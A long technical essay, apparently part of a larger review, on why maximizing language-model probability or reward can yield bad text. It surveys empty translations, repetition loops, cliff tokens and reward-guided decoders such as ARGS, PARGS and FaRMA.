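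The first of the commenter's two explanations is that GPT-3 learned to predict single tokens in natural contexts, so its probabilities for whole essays are unreliable. An exhaustive search includes strange texts unlike anything in the training data. GPT-3 will assign some of them probabilities that are much too high, and the search will select those. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to errors in p as well as errors in the reward.

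The other explanation applies even if the model has no errors. A perfect model of human language might still give "good good good..." a higher probability than any one natural essay, because the number of natural essays grows exponentially with length and their total probability is divided among them. Suppose, for illustration, that each token of a natural text has an average log-probability of −2, that starting a loop has a log-probability of −50, and that each further repetition adds −0.01. The loop becomes more probable than the typical natural text after about 26 tokens. At 600 tokens, the loop's log-probability is −56 and the natural text's is −1,200. Yet a sampler would start such a loop only about once in e⁵⁰ attempts.

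Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for progress. If unreliable probabilities were the only problem, better training would eventually make exhaustive search safe. If the problem is that natural texts are too numerous, it will remain however good the model becomes, provided that repetition really is as probable in human writing as the commenter said it "might" be.

One reply argued that the scoring rule itself is mistaken. The KL term depends on a whole distribution over continuations, so it can't be reduced to a penalty on the log-probability of one continuation, or to any other score for single continuations. It includes an entropy term, and leaving that out turns a problem about distributions into a search for one text. The essay example shows what can go wrong with this substitution.

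Sampling can still be written as a search if the score includes randomness. If we add an independent random number to r(y)/β + log p(y) for every text, drawn afresh each time from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the text with the highest total is an exact sample from q. In the example of the repetitive text, the largest of the e²⁰⁰ random numbers added to natural texts will be about 200. That lifts the best natural text from −250 to about −50, while the repetitive text gets only one draw and stays near −100. The random numbers serve the same purpose as the entropy term, but they are no practical help because the search still runs over every possible text.

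Sampling reduces the optimizer's curse but doesn't eliminate it. Later in the discussion, another commenter proposed replacing strict maximisation with a softmax, which chooses each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value, much as the tilt does. The objection was that when a flawed evaluation rates one option far above the rest, a softmax chooses it nearly every time. The tilted distribution carries the same risk when β is small.

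TurnTrout said that the essay was mainly aimed at search over the whole space of plans, and that realistic planning considers only a few. Picking the best of five samples is similarly limited. The classifier can choose a bizarre text only if the base model has generated it, and five samples are very unlikely to include one.

### When better search made translations worse

Machine translation researchers had already met this problem in practice. Their systems had no separate reward and looked for the translation with the highest probability given the source sentence, usually with beam search. A bad translation could result from a search error, where the decoder missed the highest-scoring translation, or a model error, where the model gave a worse translation a higher score than a better one.

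Search errors seemed the more likely cause because the search method was so simple. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) tested this with an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so the algorithm can drop any partial translation that already scores below the best finished one. The algorithm was too slow for ordinary use, but it gave the first exact count of search errors in unrestricted neural translation.

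Beam search missed the best-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences. The best-scoring translation often contained no words, so these search errors kept a serious model error from reaching users.

An empty translation has an advantage because it consists of a single token, the end marker, while the probability of a longer one is a product of many token probabilities. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.1% at the start. A good translation with 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.08%, so the empty one scores higher.

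A translation model can score an empty translation highest even if it matches its training data perfectly. If one source sentence in a thousand had a blank in place of its translation, such a model would give the empty text a probability of 0.1%. The other 99.9% would be divided among many acceptable wordings, each of which might get less than 0.1%. Whether this is a model error depends on whether the model is supposed to describe its data or rank translations by quality.

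Less drastic improvements in search had a similar effect. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, tested an English–German system with beams of different widths. A wider beam searches more thoroughly because it keeps more partial translations. The review measured quality by BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU peaked when the beam kept ten partial translations. With wider beams, BLEU fell and the output became shorter than the references.

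These results raised doubts about the models themselves, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the goal of finding the mode. They found that the models' distributions reproduced various statistics of the training data well, while beam search strayed from them. Random samples were closer than beam search output to human translations in length and in short word sequences. The most likely translations had so little probability that they called the mode "essentially arbitrary".

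That last argument is weaker than the statistics. In the coin example, every sequence is extremely improbable, including the ordinary ones, so low probability cannot be what makes a text bad. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also argues that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but for different reasons. It examines what produces bad modes and whether methods that look for high-probability texts could still be useful.

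A user who wants a translation needs one text, though, and a random sample can be a poor one. Eikema and Aziz recommended using the whole distribution to choose it. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the translations the model would produce, which it can estimate from samples. An empty translation with a probability of 0.1% would rarely appear among the samples and would resemble almost none of the others. An approximate version of this method gave results competitive with those of the usual methods.

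The problem also appeared in open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that several earlier projects had found that maximising probability tends to produce grammatical text with little diversity. They looked for a decoding method that would fix this for any language model. Their method, nucleus sampling, draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. This keeps the randomness of sampling but excludes the long tail of very improbable tokens.

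Beam search produced good translations even though the most probable text is often bad. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira (2020), in *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, proposed that beam search's limited width favours texts that spread surprisal evenly across tokens. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. According to a hypothesis from cognitive science, speakers choosing between wordings prefer the one with more even surprisal. The paper expresses this preference as an objective that combines the log-probability of the text with a term that favours evenness.

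In the translation example above, the end marker at the start has a surprisal of 6.9, while each token of the good translation has 0.36. A penalty on sudden jumps in surprisal would therefore count heavily against the empty text. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) reports that Meister and colleagues found a strong relationship between BLEU and the variance of surprisal in translations. This supports their account, but a correlation does not show that even surprisal itself makes a translation good.

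Exact search remained useful for diagnosing models. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) points out that ordinary evaluation compares only the decoder's output with a reference, so it misses faults that the decoder happens to avoid. The paper extended exact search from the single highest-scoring translation to the top k, to examine more of what the model ranks highly.

### Newer models and repetition

The exact-search results come from 2019 translation systems, which were small by present standards and trained for a single task. We can therefore infer little from their rate of empty translations about how often an empty text would be the most probable answer from a large chat model in 2026. The entropy argument still applies, because it holds for any model that spreads its probability over many good texts.

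Repetition also occurs in newer systems. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which presents small language models that transcribe documents from images, describes cases where one token or sequence dominates the next-token probabilities and the model repeats it indefinitely. It reviews explanations based on decoding, training data and the internal workings of the networks, and concludes that decoding is not the only cause.

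The training data seem to matter a great deal to how much a model repeats itself. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetitive output and repetition in the training data. When they selectively blocked the model's attention to repeated words during training, repetitive output fell significantly, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone. The findings also fit the idea that a model can rank repetition highly because it learned its data well.

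### How short-sighted decoding can hide a bad optimum

In the translation example, greedy decoding chooses a first word with a probability of 70% over the end marker, which has 0.1%. It never goes back to the empty translation, even though that is more probable than the finished translation. A narrow beam usually avoids the empty translation too, because several first words have probabilities above 0.1% and push it out. A beam wide enough to keep the empty translation will choose it, because its 0.1% is higher than the finished translation's 0.08%. A more thorough search therefore makes this unwanted output more likely.

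This protection depends on where the improbable step comes. The empty translation requires an unlikely token immediately, so greedy decoding avoids it. It also avoids a loop that starts with an unlikely token. But if every step into a loop is the most probable one at that point, greedy decoding enters the loop.

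## Prefixes that look strong to the language model and lead to poor text

Loops are one example of how a probable token can lead to a prefix with a low value V. For a pass-or-fail reward, V is the chance that the finished text will pass. A prefix is misleading when the model gives it a higher probability than an alternative that usually leads to better text.

### Probability divided among many continuations

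Suppose a model starts an explanation with "The" 60% of the time and with "Because" 40% of the time. Sixty vague explanations start with "The", each with a probability of 1%, and six of them are correct. Two clear explanations start with "Because", each with a probability of 20%, and both are correct. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and ends with one of the vague texts, most likely an incorrect one. Yet among the correct texts, 87% of the probability belongs to those that start with "Because". (A later section works this effect out for the power distribution.)

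A right answer can also lose because its probability is split among several wordings. Suppose a model gives the right city a total probability of 60%, split evenly among three ways of writing its name, and gives a wrong city 25% under a single name. Greedy decoding picks the wrong city, while random sampling would name the right one 60% of the time. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in a substantial fraction of false answers from instruction-tuned models, the model had given non-negligible probability to the correct concept. These cases differed from matched correct answers in how the probability was divided among wordings. Such errors were more frequent in larger models.

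### Common words that lose information

A common token can be the most likely continuation because it fits almost any context, but choosing it can leave out a fact the text needs. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In one arithmetic problem, the host of a birthday party shares cookies with four friends. After "There are 4 friends", greedy decoding chose a comma, and the solution divided the cookies among the friends alone and answered 18. The word "invited", which had a probability of 16% at that point, leads to a solution that also counts the host and reaches the correct answer, 15.

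Liu and colleagues traced the comma's advantage to a component of the model's output layer that favours tokens in proportion to how common they were in the training data. When they reduced this component to 65% of its strength at every token, "invited" ranked first. On 1,536 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, the same change removed 14.3% of the errors, raising accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Changes of the same size in a random direction only made the results worse.

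The cookie problem is an illustration, and the accuracy figures don't measure how many errors begin with a common word. The effect was also weak in most other models. All nine models that Liu and colleagues tested improved at their best setting, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. Some improvement was likely by chance, because each model's result was the best of many settings.

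### Prefixes that a model completes badly

The value of a prefix depends on which model finishes it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models that write long solutions before answering. Some were "students", smaller models trained on solutions written by a larger "teacher".

One student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, had to pair twelve letters into six two-letter words and calculate a probability. It correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept repeating that each word is a pair in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues gave its teacher, QwQ-32B, the prefix that ended just before the final loop. With greedy decoding, the teacher avoided the loop and made substantial progress.

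Pipis and colleagues blame errors in what the student learned. The experiment does not show that the student had seen few such prefixes in training. They demonstrate one mechanism with small models that learn to find a path through a star-shaped graph. In the training data, the path takes the correct arm of the star 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot work out which of five arms is correct does best in training by giving each of them 14%. Returning to the start, still at 30%, is then the most probable step, so greedy decoding repeats it over and over. In a real solution, the next useful step may be similarly hard to identify, while restating a known fact is always easy.

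### Repetition that feeds on itself

Each repetition makes the next one more probable. Pipis and colleagues describe this feedback as a catalyst for loops that begin for other reasons. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), the effect is stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. If the chance of repeating a line stayed at 90%, a sampler would leave the loop after about ten repetitions on average, but at 99.9% it would take about a thousand. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop once repetition is the most probable step.

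Pipis and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. All the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperature on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Under greedy decoding, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its solutions, and a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its solutions, compared with 4% for its teacher. The student's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

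Some loops don't repeat any sentences at first. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, sensibly started again and made the same mistake.

Higher temperatures removed most loops, but the students' solutions remained longer than the teacher's. Random choices let the model leave a loop without making the useful step more probable.

### Measuring success along a solution

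A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so researchers can estimate V by cutting a solution short, sampling many continuations and counting how many reach the right answer. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* for Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME. They sampled 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes per solution. In the solutions they display, the success rate was high from the early prefixes, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Inserting "Wait" or a short instruction at the cut made little difference.

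Part of this pattern follows from looking only at failures. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, its chance of success must fall from 70% to zero over the course of every failed solution. The measurements also show that this drop can be abrupt.

Researchers had already tried to trace such drops to single tokens. The 2024 technical report on Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, describes repeatedly splitting solutions into smaller pieces to find "pivotal tokens", where the chance of success changed by at least 0.2. These were then used to build training examples that differed in one token. In 2025, Lin and colleagues defined "critical tokens" as those where the chance of success has fallen to zero and stays below 5% from then on.

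Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the earlier moment at which the chance of success falls. They sampled 64 continuations after every token of a solution. If p̂ₜ is the share that reach the correct answer after token t, the token is a cliff when

p̂ₜ₋₁ − p̂ₜ > 0.1 + 1.645 √([p̂ₜ₋₁(1 − p̂ₜ₋₁) + p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)] / 64).

The square root is the standard error of the difference, so the threshold is higher where the estimates are noisier. It ranges from 0.18 to 0.24, and is about 0.24 for one solution's fall from 0.69 to 0.34.

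One cliff occurred in a problem that required the prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 2, 3, 7 and 13. Llama-3.1-8B wrote "2 * 2 * 7", with a 7 in place of the 3, and most continuations from there led to a wrong answer. The solution omitted the 3 from the sum of the distinct factors and gave 22 instead of 25.

Ko and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (school arithmetic), 100 from MATH500 (harder mathematics) and all 30 from the 2025 AIME. This gave 1,610 solutions. Generating the continuations took about 4,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

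They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 solutions, and the other 78% of solutions had none. Of the solutions with a cliff, 47% had more than one, and 32% still reached the correct answer. The count depends heavily on the threshold. Raising its fixed part from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves 202 cliffs, and raising it to 0.4 leaves 80.

### What deleting a cliff token recovers

To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues took the failed solutions that contained a cliff and went back to the first one. They sampled 64 new continuations from the prefix that ends with the cliff token and 64 from the prefix just before it. These are some of the results:

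| Model and problems | Failed solutions | Success with the token kept | Success with the token deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM1K | 21 | 23% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 21 | 15% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH500 | 14 | 39% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 9 | 34% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM1K | 4 | 36% | 38% |

The new continuations are independent of the ones used to identify the cliffs, so the two columns would be about equal if every cliff were a chance fluctuation. They differ clearly for the Llama models. For Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B on MATH500, the difference is within the margin of error.

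Ko and colleagues also stress that once the token was deleted, at least one of the 64 attempts succeeded for every solution. This was nearly certain in advance, because a cliff can occur only where the measured success rate is at least 18%, and at that rate all 64 attempts would fail about three times in a million. With the token kept, the share of solutions with at least one success ranged from 67% to 100%.

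Deleting the first cliff also led to a higher success rate than deleting the critical token in 18 of 19 combinations of model and problem set. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on the AIME, where neither deletion raised success above about 1%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the success rate was 43.4% after deleting the cliff and 11.5% after deleting the critical token. The comparison covers all failed solutions and counts a solution without the relevant token as zero.

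The definitions explain much of this advantage. The prefix before a cliff has a success rate of at least 18%, while the prefix before a critical token may already have a success rate near zero. Still, the result shows that failures often begin well before success reaches zero, so a method that waits until then goes back too late.

A cliff can occur away from the mistake. In a solution by Qwen3-4B, success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but the wrong calculation was elsewhere. After the model wrote "But wait" and started to correct its arithmetic, success rose to 0.80. Rollouts keep the earlier text fixed, so a real difference in success between two tokens at the same place comes from how the token affects what the model writes next. Rollouts don't show why the token has that effect, and the token may be mathematically correct.

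### How often the likely token is the harmful one

The model's most probable choice accounted for 95% to 97% of all tokens in the solutions, but only 38% to 82% of the cliff tokens, depending on the model. A less probable token was therefore between 7 and 43 times as likely to be a cliff as the most probable one. When Ko and colleagues replaced 17 improbable cliff tokens from Qwen3-8B with the most probable token, success rose in 15 cases.

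The 38% to 82% is also too high, because it includes cliffs that cannot be real. About 29% of all cliffs were tokens that the model had given a probability above 99%. The chance of success before a token is an average over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Writing a token with a probability of 99% can therefore lower that chance by at most one percentage point, and a cliff requires a drop of 18 points. Ko and colleagues call these deterministic cliffs and interpret them as confident errors, partly because Qwen3 models of different sizes choose the same tokens.

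Chance is the most likely explanation. If the true success rate stays at 50%, two estimates from 64 continuations will differ enough to count as a cliff about 0.3% of the time. A solution with 300 such tokens would have about 0.9 false cliffs on average. False cliffs are rarer when the success rate is close to zero or 100%, but Ko and colleagues compared estimates at every token of 1,610 solutions, so there were many chances for them to occur.

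Without the near-certain tokens, the model's most probable choice accounts for about a third of the cliffs in the Llama models and 58% to 66% in the Qwen and Gemma models. Some of these cliffs are presumably noise too. Noise would also help explain why deletion recovered less in the Qwen and Gemma models, which had the largest shares of near-certain cliffs.

The same averaging can hide a bad choice. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and leads to success 20% of the time, while an alternative has a probability of 1% and leads to success 90% of the time. The chance of success before the choice is 20.7%, so writing the likely token lowers it by only 0.7 points, and no cliff appears even though the alternative was far better. Measuring drops therefore misses the cases where the model assigns the highest probabilities to worse tokens, and those cases matter most for greedy decoding.

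Comparing the tokens directly avoids this problem. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) continues a solution several times with the chosen token and several times with the best alternative at the same place, then subtracts one success rate from the other. In the example, the difference would be −70 points. The experiments apply this measure only where the most probable token is less than about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, so they also leave out confident choices.

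All these measurements come from mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Ko and colleagues chose their problems at random and kept every solution, so the overall counts don't rest on selected examples. The deletion results are based on 1 to 31 failed solutions for each combination of model and problem set.

### Positions that hardly matter

At many positions, the choice of token makes little difference. Between 64% and 78% of the tokens in the solutions that Ko and colleagues studied were near-certain, so they could hardly change the chance of success. The choice can also matter little when the alternatives are very improbable. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to start its solutions to GSM8K problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens. The top token had an average probability of 65%, and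 the twentieth about one in 77,000. Solutions were correct 87.69% of the time when they started with the top token and 85.41% when they started with the twentieth.

The first token of such a solution is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To", which places very little constraint on what follows. Kim and No found similarly small differences in other instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters. In the base version of Gemma4-31B, however, solutions became less accurate as the first token became less probable.

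If only some positions matter, a decoder could save computation by exploring alternatives only there. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, tried this with a single fork per problem. They generated up to 2,048 tokens greedily, chose one position, sampled 32 continuations from it and took the most common answer. This used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 solutions from the start, with accuracy ranging from 4.8 points lower to 4.0 points higher.

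On the 2024 AIME, 83% of the forks fell in the middle of a key step or right after one, often at an equals sign, an operator or a digit. Forking in the first two fifths of the greedy text often seemed to lower accuracy, although on the 2025 AIME, forking from the second fifth onwards worked well. Each problem had only one fork, so the early and late forks came from different problems, and differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern.

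These forks also probably do not mark the points where the model is uncertain. Al-Khalili and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each position and chose the position with the lowest average. They call this the point of lowest confidence, but the formula as they state it tends to select positions where the model is confident. If one token has 99% of the probability and nine others split the rest equally, the average is about −6.1. If all ten are equally probable, it is −2.3. In a test with one model on the 2024 AIME, choosing the highest average instead gave the same accuracy, 86.0%. The experiments show that forking late can save tokens, but they are weak evidence about which tokens determine a solution.

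### The first token of a factual answer

A first token matters much more when it nearly determines the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models factual questions and then supplied the first token of the correct answer. The models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, had 270 million to 72 billion parameters. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers with at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy.

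However, the correct first token is also a hint. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues controlled for this in four models by comparing the correct first token with an incorrect one that fit the same type of answer and was about as probable. They used questions for which the correct token was not among the model's top candidates. The models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the improvement therefore reflects knowledge the models had but failed to use, though the hint may account for much of the rest.

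The cue worked best when the model already ranked the right starting token near the top. It corrected about two thirds of the errors when that token was the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when it ranked below 1,000th.

Finding the right start without knowing the answer was much harder. Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters with Llama-3.1-8B and used the model's own scores to choose among the resulting answers. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the search gained only about as much as beam search. The model continued the correct start more confidently than most alternatives, but usually less confidently than its own wrong start.

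## Prefixes that look strong to the reward model and lead to poor text

A reward model can offset the high probability a language model gives to a bad prefix, but only if it scores good prefixes higher than bad ones. Most reward models are trained on comparisons of finished texts. A decoder that uses one to choose the next token applies it to unfinished texts, which were not in its training data. The reward model can then give high scores to prefixes that lead to poor text.

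### One token at a time with ARGS

The simplest decoder of this kind comes from *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), whose name stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. At each step, the decoder does the following:

1. It takes the k most probable next tokens, usually ten.
2. It appends each of them to the prefix.
3. It scores each extended prefix with a reward model trained on finished texts.
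4. It multiplies the score by a weight w and adds the result to the token's log-probability.
5. It keeps the token with the highest total.

For a prefix x and a candidate token a, the total is

log p(a | x) + w r(xa).

The main experiments used w = 1.5, so one extra point of reward offsets a 4.5-fold difference in probability. A token with a probability of 10% therefore ranks above one with 40% if the prefix ending in it scores a point higher. A variant samples from the k candidates instead of taking the best. At a temperature of 1, this is token-level guidance limited to k tokens, with w in place of 1/β.

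Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. That percentage means little, because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, and adding a constant to every score would change the percentage. The reward model that guided decoding also scored the results.

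In a separate check on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding 64% of the time, but at least as good as sampling from the most probable tokens only 54% of the time. Both figures include ties, so ARGS may have lost to plain sampling as often as it won. Some of its advantage over greedy decoding probably came from avoiding repetition. For example, when a user wanted help with a Christmas light show, the greedy output included the question of how many strings of lights to connect three times, while the ARGS output suggested equipment and a test run.

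Raising the weight w increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. The responses also became less similar in meaning to their prompts. Under the exact tilted distribution, a stronger tilt can never lower the average reward, so the fall suggests that some high-scoring prefixes led to low-scoring texts. Khanov and colleagues suspected that a large weight favours "short-term rewards".

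### What training on finished texts leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished texts may give an unfinished text any score. The training loss doesn't include scores for prefixes, so it doesn't determine them.

One can also think of a text's reward as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The comparisons constrain only the total. If a three-token text has a reward of 3, each token might contribute 1, the last token might contribute all 3, or the first might contribute 5 and the other two together subtract 2.

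If every unfinished text scores zero, the decoder follows the base model until the last token. In the earlier two-token tree, this is the rule that tilts only the second token, and its average reward is 1.37.

Other scores do harm. Suppose that β = 1 and the scorer gives prefix A a 1 and prefix B a 0, while scoring all four finished texts correctly. The weights for the first token become 0.7 × e = 1.90 for A and 0.3 for B, so decoding starts with A 86% of the time. Even with the second token tilted correctly, the average reward falls to 1.02. On the objective J, which subtracts a penalty for diverging from the base model, this decoder scores 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the base model without steering.

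Rashid and colleagues' theorem describes what the training loss permits, but it doesn't predict how real reward models behave. A neural network uses the same weights for finished and unfinished texts, so what it learns from one affects its scores for the other, sometimes making them less accurate. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that a reward model's score also depends on how well-formed a text is, so a word cut in half can lower the score of the better prefix.

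Rashid and colleagues tested a real reward model on 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people then picked the more promising summary in each pair. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, which is about chance. This is only weak evidence of how serious the problem is, because there were ten pairs at each length and people had to guess how the cut summaries would continue.

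### Training the scorer on prefixes

The natural remedy is to include prefixes in the training. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, did this with texts that people had rated for a single quality, such as toxicity. They trained GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019, to predict the rating of the whole text from each of its prefixes. For a text with T tokens and a rating R, the loss is

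Σ t (r_t − R)² / Σ t, summed over t = 1, …, T,

where r_t is the prediction after t tokens. The factor t gives longer prefixes more influence, so in a 20-token text the last prediction counts 20 times as much as the first. The loss is lowest when each prefix's score equals the average rating of the training texts that begin with it. (A later section examines scorers trained to predict the final reward.)

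During generation, the decoder adds a multiple of these scores to the log-probabilities of the k most probable tokens and samples from the result. Deng and Raffel tested it with GPT-2 Large and measured toxicity with a separate classifier. Its text was less toxic than that of every method they compared it with, including several that retrain the language model. Stronger guidance reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent.

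Toxicity is an easy case for scoring prefixes, because one toxic word can determine the rating regardless of what follows. The test continuations were also at most 20 tokens long. The quality of a long argument depends much more on text the decoder has not yet written.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, still uses comparisons between pairs of texts. It cuts both texts at the same length and labels the preferred text's prefix as the preferred one. Individual labels can be wrong, since a good text may have a weak prefix. With enough data, however, the difference between two prefixes' scores becomes the log-odds that a text starting with one is preferred to a text starting with the other. If texts starting with the first prefix are preferred 73% of the time, that prefix scores one point higher.

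These log-odds still differ from log V, which the exact rule requires. In the tree, suppose that the base model writes the training texts and that a text with reward r₁ beats one with reward r₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Texts that start with B then beat texts that start with A 65% of the time, so B scores 0.62 higher, but the exact rule requires a difference of 1.74. A win counts only once however large the margin, so the comparisons understate the value of the ending of B that has a reward of 3.

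### The distribution that PARGS samples

Rashid and colleagues also worked out which distribution their decoder samples. Let s(x) be the score of a prefix, and define a separate tilted distribution over prefixes of each length i:

q_i(x) = p(x) exp(w s(x)) / Z_i.

If x has i − 1 tokens, PARGS chooses the next token a with a probability proportional to

q_i(xa) / q_{i−1}(x).

The exact rule has the same form, but its numerator and denominator come from a single distribution q. Here they come from two distributions, q_i and q_{i−1}, that generally conflict, because summing q_i over all possible last tokens does not give q_{i−1}. So the ratios don't sum to one, and the decoder has to renormalise them at every step, which introduces the error described earlier.

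The result applies to any prefix score, including those in the sampling version of ARGS. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it doesn't affect the choice. The formula describes token-level guidance in general and does not show a benefit of training on prefixes.

Users receive finished texts, and J depends on the rewards of those texts, which is a good reason to prefer the distribution over whole texts. Rashid and colleagues, however, argue that none of the distributions q_i is necessarily better than the others. They acknowledge that sampling exactly from the distribution over whole texts is impractical, and present PARGS as a necessary compromise.

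The compromise often improved on ARGS. When GPT-2 Large summarised Reddit posts, average reward was −0.11 with ordinary sampling, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with PARGS. These scores came from a different reward model than the one that guided PARGS. In English–German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score from 31.7 to 29.4, while a greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2. The margins of error were about 3.5 points, so both changes could be due to chance.

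PARGS can also overshoot. With ten candidates per step, raising the weight from 2 to 2.5 reduced average reward from 3.88 to 2.65.

### Scoring a prefix by its best ending

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that PARGS can give a lower score to a prefix that leads to the best possible text than to one that does not. In their example, an excellent text beats a decent one, which beats two bad ones. The excellent text and the bad ones share a prefix. That prefix wins only one of the three comparisons, so PARGS scores it 0.69 below the decent text's prefix.

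They proved the same about controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' method, which scores a prefix by the average reward of the base model's continuations. Suppose a risky prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, while a safe prefix always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers the safe prefix even though only the risky one can lead to 6.

The proof shows that that preference is a mistake for a decoder that seeks the highest possible reward. For a decoder that samples from the tilted distribution, whether it is a mistake depends on β, because the tilt favours the prefix with the higher average of exp(r/β). With β = 1, the averages are 201.7 for the risky prefix and 54.6 for the safe one, so the tilt favours the risky prefix. With β = 10, they are 1.19 and 1.49, so it favours the safe one. The averages are equal when β is about 3.

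Rashid and colleagues chose the highest possible reward as the goal. Their new method, FaRMA, aims to score each prefix by the reward of its best ending. No program can try every ending, so they train the scorer to satisfy a condition that involves only the next token:

s(x) = max s(xa), taken over all tokens a.

Training alternates between the usual loss for comparing finished texts and a second loss, ½(s(x) − max s(xa))², which penalises a prefix's score for differing from the score of its best one-token extension. The comparisons determine the scores of finished texts, and the second loss passes the best of those scores back to earlier prefixes. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix scores higher than one that leads to the best text.

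However, the base model may have almost no chance of writing the best ending. If the chance of a 6 after the risky prefix falls to one in a million, FaRMA's target for that prefix is still 6, but with β = 1 the prefix's value V falls from 201.7 to about 0.003. The decoder also adds the base model's log-probability at each step, so the improbable ending eventually lowers the text's score, but only after the decoder has chosen the risky prefix.

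The tree is kinder to FaRMA, because the good ending has a probability of one half after both A and B. Here are the results of scoring the first token in different ways, with β = 1 and the second token always tilted correctly:

| Score for the first token | Score of A | Score of B | Starts with B | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30% | 1.37 | 1.14 |
| Misleading | 1 | 0 | 14% | 1.02 | 0.78 |
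| Log-odds of winning (PARGS) | 0 | 0.62 | 44% | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 1.5 | 54% | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| Best ending (FaRMA) | 1 | 3 | 76% | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Exact (log V) | 0.62 | 2.36 | 71% | 2.24 | 1.50 |

FaRMA starts with B slightly too often. This gives it a higher average reward than the exact rule, but the penalty for the extra drift from the base model is slightly larger than the gain.

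### Speed and quality

FaRMA's clearest advantage is speed. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) identifies repeated calls to the reward model as the main source of inefficiency in token-level guidance, since the decoder must score each candidate separately. FaRMA's network scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass over the prefix. For an average summary in the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts, ARGS called the reward model about 597 times and FaRMA about 53 times. FaRMA took 2.99 seconds to generate a summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier methods.

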